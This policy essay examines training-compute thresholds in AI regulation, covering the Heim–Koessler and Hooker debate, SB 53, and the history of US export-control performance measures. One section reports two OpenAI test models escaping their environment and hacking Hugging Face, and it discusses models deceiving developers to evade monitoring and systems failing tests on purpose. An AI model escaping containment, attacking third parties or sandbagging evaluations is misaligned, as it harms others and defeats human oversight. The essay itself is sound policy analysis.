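But a bad division of compute between parameters and training tokens can put two models in the wrong order. The formula predicts a loss of 1.88 for a model with a trillion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, and 1.85 for one with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens. The first took 1.08 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and the second took 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the EU's threshold would cover only the model with the higher predicted loss.

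In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is still the best quantity for deciding which models to examine more closely. It is easy to calculate. For example, one A100, a common chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than half a million A100s running for a week. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also costs money, so a threshold mostly spares small developers. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker, less dangerous model.

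They did not think the lack of a standard way to count operations mattered much, because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a counting error of 30% equals a little over two months of growth.

They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they want governments to use it only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A government could require some precautions from the start, as long as developers can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. They think most rules about AI shouldn't depend on compute at all.

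### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Much of the evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best small model.

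These comparisons use parameter counts, which make the misordering look larger than it is for training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but only about five times as much training compute (3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP against 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>). Compute still puts the two models in the wrong order, but by a smaller margin than parameters do.

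Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can justify a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> over a higher or lower one. Larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak memorised private data, but these problems exist far below either threshold. Hooker sees the US threshold, which no model exceeded at first, as a precaution against dangers nobody had yet seen. Hooker recommends a threshold that moves each year with the models being released, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

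Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what compute thresholds are for and misdescribed the rules that use them. They accept that better methods weaken the link between compute and risk, but they expect this to happen gradually, leaving time to adjust the threshold. They also expect regulators to add other measures as the link weakens. Both sides therefore agree that compute shouldn't be the only measure, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide which models get examined. That depends on how closely capability follows compute.

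### How close is the link?

Within one developer's family of models, training compute and capability are strongly linked. Ruan and colleagues found one dominant component in benchmark scores and concluded that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability. A larger model is therefore usually better than a smaller one from the same family, but a smaller model from a more efficient family can outperform it.

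Suppose that models' efficiency follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, and that a typical model gets either about three times as much out of its compute as the average or about a third as much. A model that used a hundred times as much compute as another would then be more capable more than 99% of the time. With ten times as much compute, it would be more capable 92% of the time, and with twice as much, only 66% of the time. Ranking by compute would therefore reliably separate small models from huge ones, but it would do little better than chance at ordering two models just above and just below a threshold.

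Developers rarely publish their compute, so nobody outside the companies can replace this assumed spread with a good estimate for today's leading models. The best recent evidence is about loss instead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use loss, among other measures, to set common limits on development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own losses and warned that loss doesn't reflect what models learn after pre-training through reinforcement learning.

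The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, with capability measured on an index called AECI.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer. Going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points with no visible change in loss, while going to GPT-4.5 added only 10 points, even though it lowered the loss by far more than any other step in the table. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved with almost no change in loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss with its own software, so an OpenAI figure can't be compared directly with an Anthropic one.

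A law that counts all training compute does better than loss here, because it includes the operations used for reinforcement learning. But it counts every operation equally, and some add much more capability than others, so a model could become much more capable with little increase in its official total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

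Two models from February 2025 show how this can affect a legal threshold. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to a statement from Anthropic recorded by Willison (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below that level and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore cover GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on the index, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 140.

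This is probably not a reversal, because GPT-4.5 may well know more than Claude. Its training run was much larger, and knowledge depended mostly on size in Zhou and colleagues' tests. If GPT-4.5 does know more, whether the threshold picked the wrong model depends on how much weight legislators give to knowledge.

### Where the link breaks

Better training methods are the most likely source of true reversals, because they tend to improve many abilities at once. If they have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, three years of progress is equivalent to 16 times as much compute, and a small new model can beat a large old one at everything. Choosing training data more carefully has a similar effect. Hooker cites research showing that removing duplicates and low-value text lets developers train on less data, and so with fewer operations, without losing performance.

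Regulators could in principle correct for this by using "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the methods. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Measuring it would require comparing each developer's secret methods with a common standard.

Inference compute mostly causes ranking errors that depend on how capabilities are weighted. Working on a problem for longer makes a model better at mathematics and programming, but doesn't give it facts it never learned. A small model at high effort may therefore beat a larger one at reasoning and still know less. This would be a reversal only if the small model had also caught up in knowledge, or if the comparison covered only reasoning.

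Distillation can cause either kind of error. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, then uses its answers to train a student with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The student will usually be somewhat weaker than the teacher, so compute puts them in the right order. But the student could be better at everything than a rival's model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with older methods. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would cover the rival's model and leave out the student, which is a reversal. If the teacher's answers were only about programming, the student would probably be ahead of the rival's model only in programming, and whether compute ranked them wrongly would depend on the weight given to each capability.

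Training a model on specialised data causes only weight-dependent errors as long as the model is worse than others at something else. A small model trained on DNA sequences may be the best in the world at designing viruses, but it doesn't dominate a chatbot that can write essays. We therefore can't use dominance to show that a law is wrong to leave out the specialised model, even though this may be the most dangerous gap. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they leave part of this problem to rules outside the laws on general-purpose models.

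A developer might also organise its work so that much of the computing doesn't count, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow counting rules would make this easier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

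The text of the law and the state's own explanation suggest that something other than the compute threshold left this incident outside regulation, although the threshold looks responsible. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10<sup>26</sup> line alone.

Two conditions have to hold before a developer must report. The reporting clause, which Counsel Stack reproduces, applies to a critical safety incident that involves one of the developer's frontier models. The compute threshold appears only in the definition of a frontier model. The enacted law, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

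- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
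- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

LawAI, a legal research group, points out that three of the four kinds require actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face was a break-in with no reported deaths or injuries, so only the fourth kind might have applied. LawAI thinks it is far from clear whether the law required a report. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, an explanation based on the kind of incident rather than the size of the model.

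The attack therefore most likely didn't meet the definition of an incident. The two models may also have been trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, since OpenAI hasn't published their training compute. But a lower compute threshold would not have made the attack reportable, because it lacked the required harm or deception.

The change OpenAI then requested also concerns incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models that are still in training or evaluation, and wants the law to cover behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without changing the compute threshold.

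The compute threshold did identify the right company. GPT-4.5 had already made OpenAI a "frontier developer", and some duties apply to the whole company. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the requirement that large developers publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For duties like this, the threshold only has to identify companies that have trained at least one very large model, which is much easier than putting all their models in order. Incident reports, however, depend on which model was involved.

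Legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue that makes a company a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. The existing reporting rule did not stop the state from acting, but the lawsuit came four months after the attack.

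Two days later the state published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The official summary, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends more incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It also recommends letting the state limit AI systems that design their own successors. None of these proposals changes the compute threshold. But the summary proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, and if "all" is meant literally, those standards would not need a compute threshold.

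### Most Claude models are below the line

McCandlish's other statement is much stronger evidence against a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. On 4 December 2026, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese newswire 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) carries the same statement. IT之家 reports that some of the models were well below the threshold and that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

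As backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so Anthropic didn't get below the threshold by leaving out those stages.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. Anthropic didn't say which models exceeded that threshold. If Fable 5 or Mythos 5 did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and has the duties that apply to whole companies. But its models below the threshold aren't "frontier models" under the state laws, however capable they are.

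The threshold probably causes reversals here. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is very likely better than Grok 3, an older model above the line, at coding, science, mathematics and cybersecurity. If so, a law that covers Grok 3 but not the Claude model ranks the two in the wrong order on those abilities, however they are weighted. Confirming the reversal would require scores for both models on every ability relevant to the law, and Grok 3 might still do better on a test of obscure facts.

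The gap may widen as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, which McCandlish expects to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much. Heim and Koessler assumed in their defence that efficiency would improve gradually enough for regulators to keep up. If AI research makes it improve faster, a threshold that officials review once a year could be badly out of date between reviews.

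The disclosure also matters for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN argues that the disclosure makes such agreements look much weaker, since developers could build dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and that newer methods make each operation worth three times as much, in which case a developer would still need about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match it.

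### Would a lower line save the filter?

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a first filter depends on its two kinds of mistake having different consequences. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and the regulator lets it go. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody tests it, so nobody discovers the mistake. It is therefore acceptable for a first filter to catch too many models, but not to miss the most capable ones.

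Suppose, for example, that regulators take the five invented systems, examine every one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and keep those that score at least 70 in cyber.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Cyber score | Result with a 10<sup>26</sup> filter | Result with a 10<sup>25</sup> filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 70 | Tested and kept | Tested and kept |
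| B | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 85 | Never tested | Tested and kept |
| C | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 65 | Tested and released | Tested and released |
| D | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 20 | Never tested | Never tested |
| E | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 18 | Never tested | Never tested |

With the higher filter, the test correctly releases C but can't catch B, the best system at hacking. Lowering the filter to 10<sup>25</sup> brings B into the test without adding any burden on A or C.

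Anthropic wants a change of this kind. IT之家 reports that Anthropic described 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large AI developers. McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds.

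Others have long suspected Anthropic's motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture", or promoting rules that would hold back its competitors, and of driving state regulation that hurt start-ups. Anthropic had not yet proposed 10<sup>25</sup>, but the same charge can be made against the lower threshold, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue. Both positions can be true, because a rule can cover more of Anthropic's models than any other company's and still be hardest on a smaller company with one.

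By Epoch AI's count from May 2026, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have covered about six times as many identified models as a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. At the speed in the European Commission's example, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $11 million, compared with $112 million for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A well-funded start-up could afford the smaller run but probably not the larger one.

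Complying can require much more than paperwork. OpenAI said the stronger security it introduced after the attack on Hugging Face took substantial engineering work and compute, and delayed its research. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a concern that smaller competitors might not be able to afford such measures if California made them compulsory, as OpenAI has asked.

The size of this problem depends on which companies the threshold covers and what it requires of them. A lower threshold that applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue would cost start-ups nothing directly, and Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. But a small company could then train a very capable model without being covered, which is the kind of gap the lower threshold was meant to close. If the threshold required only a short notification and a set of tests, legislators could apply it to small companies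 too, and the cost to them would be more tolerable.

California's existing threshold isn't much of a filter in Heim and Koessler's sense, because no later test releases the developer of a harmless model from its duties. The EU's threshold comes closer, because providers can rebut the classification of a harmless model above it, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it.

Lowering the compute threshold also helps only for a limited time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, they would cancel a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two and a half years. Legislators would then have to lower it again and regulate still smaller developers.

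No reasonable compute threshold would include D, the biology specialist. A threshold low enough to include D would also include E, the weakest system, so the regulator would have to test every system on the list to find D.

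## What happened when export controls ranked computers and chips by one number?

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began using a single number to decide which computers companies needed a licence to export. Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, missiles and submarines, so the government wanted to keep the fastest ones from countries such as China and Russia. The department has since changed the measure several times, usually because the old one ranked some machine or chip wrongly. Export controls have used thresholds for much longer than rules on model training have, and computers and chips are simpler than AI models.

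### Composite Theoretical Performance

The 1991 measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It has three steps:

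1. Find the highest rate at which each computing element, such as an arithmetic unit, can perform operations.
2. Multiply that rate by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the word length, the number of bits in each number the element works on. This factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit and 1/2 for 16-bit.
3. Add up the elements, starting with the fastest and giving the others less weight. If they share memory, each one after the first counts for 0.75. If they don't, the weight falls from 0.75 to 0.30 as the number of elements grows, and slow connections reduce it further.

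Composite theoretical performance (CTP) was already an index with chosen weights. Under its formula, a machine with 256 identical elements, separate memories and fast connections rated about 130 times as high as one element.

The MTOPS rating was calculated from a machine's design rather than measured by running programs on it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the rating depended almost entirely on a processor's clock speed and largely ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. The formula counted connection speed only up to 20 megabytes per second, so it could not distinguish between faster connections.

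Government and industry experts who met in December 1997 concluded that a system's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. A computer rated at 20,000 MTOPS might therefore outperform one rated at 30,000, but a limit set between those ratings would cover only the higher-rated, slower computer.

### A limit that followed the market

The government grouped countries into tiers, with a separate limit for each. China, Russia, India and Israel were all in the third.

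| Date | Limit for third-tier countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives the limit of 28,000, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records the increase from 85,000 to 190,000. From 1996 to 2002, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months.

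The government raised the limit so often because it based it on the computers that would soon be on sale. In August 2000 it expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. This made sense if officials could not control mass-produced computers, but it did not show that the newly permitted computers were harmless. GAO found that the President's report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses that ran on computers rated up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those 172 uses, 47 ran on computers rated between the old limit and the new one.

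### Clusters of ordinary computers

Even a well-chosen limit would not have dealt with clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work together over a network. By May 1999, people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, although none of the individual computers needed a licence. That rating was two and a half times the limit the government set the following year.

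Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, according to Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory. They were also harder to operate, and some problems can't be split into parts that run side by side. But linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost, and the software was widely available. GAO concluded that the export control system was ineffective.

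A better formula for rating single computers could not have solved this, because the rule classified one machine at a time and a buyer could combine many. A government advisory committee considered three replacements for MTOPS, and none dealt with clusters:

- Counting processors would have been simpler, but the industry didn't agree on what counts as one processor.
- Power use per MTOPS, adjusted for the size of the case, could differ between two equally fast computers.
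- A standard benchmark would have measured real performance, but changing a computer's operating system would have changed its score. Industry representatives also warned that designers could get around any particular benchmark.

Other experts suggested controlling any computer fast enough to make the list of the world's 500 most powerful. This limit would have risen as computers got faster, just as a definition of "frontier" AI based on the best current models changes as models improve.

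### Adjusted Peak Performance

After GAO's review, a panel of government and industry representatives met to develop a replacement for CTP. By 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided that CTP had "significant shortcomings in the ranking of computers". It overrated cheap processors by as much as a factor of two, because it counted the short operations they used for sound and video. It also arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which perform the same calculation on a long row of numbers at once and were especially useful for military work.

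The replacement was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = W<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>

R is how many additions and multiplications each processor can perform per second on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second.

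A vector computer that could perform 1 trillion operations per second therefore scored 0.9, above the limit, while a computer with ordinary processors that could perform 2 trillion scored 0.6, below it. The computer with the lower peak speed scored higher because the government chose the weights to roughly estimate each type's performance in real applications, which it cared about rather than peak speed.

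APP did not solve the problem of clusters. Processors connected only by a local network did not count towards a computer's score, and officials set the limit partly because China had already built fast clusters. Officials had also considered formulas that included the speed of memory or of connections between processors, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

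Excluding short operations meant that cheap processors were no longer overrated, but it later made APP a poor measure for AI. Neural networks can be trained with 16-bit or shorter numbers, and a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it trains AI. The government still uses APP for whole computers but needed another measure for AI chips.

### October 2022: processing and connection speed

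The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip could reach it with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.
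- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.

Connection speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. The limits closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, which had a processing performance of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600.

Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but the same processing performance. The A800 was a modified A100, and the H800 was a modified version of the newer H100. The H20 came after the rule had changed again. The table applies both rules to all five chips, using Nvidia's specifications.

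| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Above the October 2022 limits? | Above the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The 2022 rule covered the A100 but not the H800, which had more than three times the processing performance but slower connections to other chips. Neither chip was better on both of the rule's measures. But for training AI, the rule gave connection speed too much weight, because engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data or keep calculating while they wait for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

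### October 2023: processing and density

The government reached a similar conclusion within a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some chips not covered by the 2022 controls were nearly as good for training AI as those that were. It dropped the condition on connection speed, so a processing performance of 4,800 was now enough by itself for a chip to be controlled. This change brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

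It also renamed the measure "total processing performance" (TPP) and defined it more precisely. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation", so there was more than one way to calculate a chip's performance.

Even with the connection test removed, buyers could still get around the rule by buying a larger number of smaller chips. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also above the main limits if its density is at least 5.92.

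The density test makes it harder, but not impossible, to avoid the rule by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,900 and an area of 800 square millimetres, giving it a density of 6.1. If the manufacturer instead made three chips a third of the size, each would have a TPP of 1,633 and the same density, so the rule would still cover them. If it made four chips a quarter of the size, each would have a TPP of 1,225 and the rule would not cover them.

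A lower tier covers less powerful data-centre chips. It includes those with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these to China if they notified the US government first and it did not object.

### The H20, and what processing performance leaves out

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was below all of these limits. Its TPP was 2,368 and its density was about 2.9, because Nvidia gave it much less processing power than the H100 on roughly the same area of silicon. But its memory was faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35, and neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule counted memory speed.

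The two chips are incomparable on processing and memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, so which chip is better depends on the work. Suppose a model has 35 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each. It takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on either chip.

Training it on 2 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. At half their maximum speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 10 days and 1,000 H20s about 66. The H100 is clearly better for this task because it has more processing power.

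When the H20 answers a single user, it has to read all 70 gigabytes of the model from memory to produce each token, but it performs only two operations per parameter. The reading takes about 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes half a millisecond, so the chip's weak processing hardly matters.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
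| Training the model with 1,000 chips | 10 days | 66 days |
| Answering one user | 48 tokens per second | 57 tokens per second |

The H100 is therefore better for training, but the H20 is better for this kind of inference. The H20's advantage disappears if a chip answers many users at once, because it can then read the parameters once and use them for every answer. In this example, the H100 becomes faster at about 45 simultaneous answers. That number would be higher if the conversations were long, since the chip also has to read those from memory.

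Inference matters more than it did when the government wrote the 2022 rule. Models that reason at length produce far more tokens per answer, and reinforcement learning uses inference during training because the model must attempt many tasks. A measure that ignores memory bandwidth therefore underrates the H20 for running models and for part of developing them.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The government allowed sales to resume that summer.

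### 2026: memory bandwidth and rented chips

Memory bandwidth entered the published rules as part of a decision to allow more exports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into practice in January. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips, but now consider each application individually if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among other conditions, the bureau caps sales to China at half of what the company ships to US customers.

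| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Limit for individual review | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The chip figures come from *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment. The MI325X dominates the H200 on these two measures and is 1% below the processing limit. As with the 28,000 MTOPS limit in 2000, the government appears to have set the limits just above products it had decided to allow.

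Comparing two chips on only one dimension can exaggerate the difference between them. The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20. This is about right for processing, where the ratio is 6.7, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's.

The memory limit affects how officials review a licence application, but the 2023 definitions still determine which chips need a licence. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that those definitions continue to apply to sales to companies headquartered in China. A chip with little processing power and very fast memory could therefore fall outside the published definitions. A chip below both limits isn't guaranteed a licence, because officials have to decide. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear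 Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the bureau pressured staff to speed up approvals.

The latest change concerns who uses the chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that a Chinese company could rent time on chips abroad that it could not legally buy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

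No measure of a chip's performance could have prevented this. As with clusters, each item was classified correctly under the rules, but the government cared about the total computing power somebody could use.

### What the record suggests for AI models

Regulators mostly changed the performance measures late, in response to products that already existed. Clusters had passed the limit by 1999, but the government kept CTP until 2006. The A800 and H800 were on sale for months before the 2023 rule covered them. The H20 first required a licence more than a year after its launch.

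Including more dimensions from the start might have helped, but officials would have had to know which ones. They considered memory bandwidth before 2006 and rejected it, two decades before they adopted it for AI chips. They used connection speed in 2022 and dropped it a year later. Adding a dimension can make a rule worse if the rule covers only products that exceed the limit on every dimension, because a manufacturer can then escape it by weakening just one.

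More detailed rules are also harder to follow. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller firms might stop legitimate exports to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation.

These difficulties arose even though chips are much easier to measure than AI models. A chip's specifications are fixed and known before anyone buys it, and the 2022 rule required exporters to use the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. But a developer has to test an AI model after training to learn its abilities, and those abilities can still change after release.

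The same certainty makes chip rules easier to avoid. Nvidia could design the H20 to have a TPP of 2,368 because it knew the limit was 2,400. A developer could likewise keep a training run just below a compute threshold. But it would be much harder to build a model that scored just below a limit on biology while staying as good as possible at everything else.

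## How can a yes-or-no rule use several measures?

The US chip rule of October 2022 covered only chips that exceeded two limits, so Nvidia could escape it by bringing a chip under just one of them. The 2023 rule covered chips that met either of two tests, which made it harder to escape. A law on AI systems that uses several measures also has to combine them, and how it combines them can matter as much as which measures it uses.

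### Any, all or average

Here are three simple rules, applied to the five invented systems.

| Rule | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| 80 or more on any ability | A, B, D |
| 60 or more on all abilities | A, B |
| An average of 60 or more | A, B, C |

All three rules are upward-closed, because a system that dominates another passes every line the other passes and has at least as high an average. Dominance therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. The rules agree on A, B and E but disagree on C, which is fairly good at everything, and D, which is excellent at biology and poor at the rest.

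The "any" rule tends to cover too many systems. If the list includes a harmless ability, such as writing poetry, the rule will cover harmless systems that are good at it. Each added test also adds a chance of error. If a system is truly below the line on ten abilities, and each test has an independent 2% chance of putting it above, the rule will wrongly cover it about 18% of the time.

The "all" rule errs in the opposite direction, by missing systems it should catch. It has the same 18% chance of missing a system that is truly above all ten lines because of one unlucky result, and it misses a specialist even when every result is accurate. An average is less sensitive to a single unlucky test, but it lets weaknesses offset strengths, so D would average only 53 even with a perfect 100 in biology.

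The rules also give developers different incentives. The next table shows the fewest points, in total, that each system would have to lose to fall outside each rule.

| System | "Any" rule | "All" rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 41 |
| B | 7 | 16 | 61 |
| C | Not covered | Not covered | 11 |
| D | 6 | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the "all" rule, A's developer could escape by lowering A's biology score from 60 to 59, and A would still be the best system at coding. Under the average rule, C's developer could escape by giving up 11 points in coding while keeping all of C's ability in biology and cyber. To escape the "any" rule, a developer has to reduce every ability that is above the line. This makes the system less dangerous in the areas that concern the legislator, unless the developer has only made it fail the tests on purpose.

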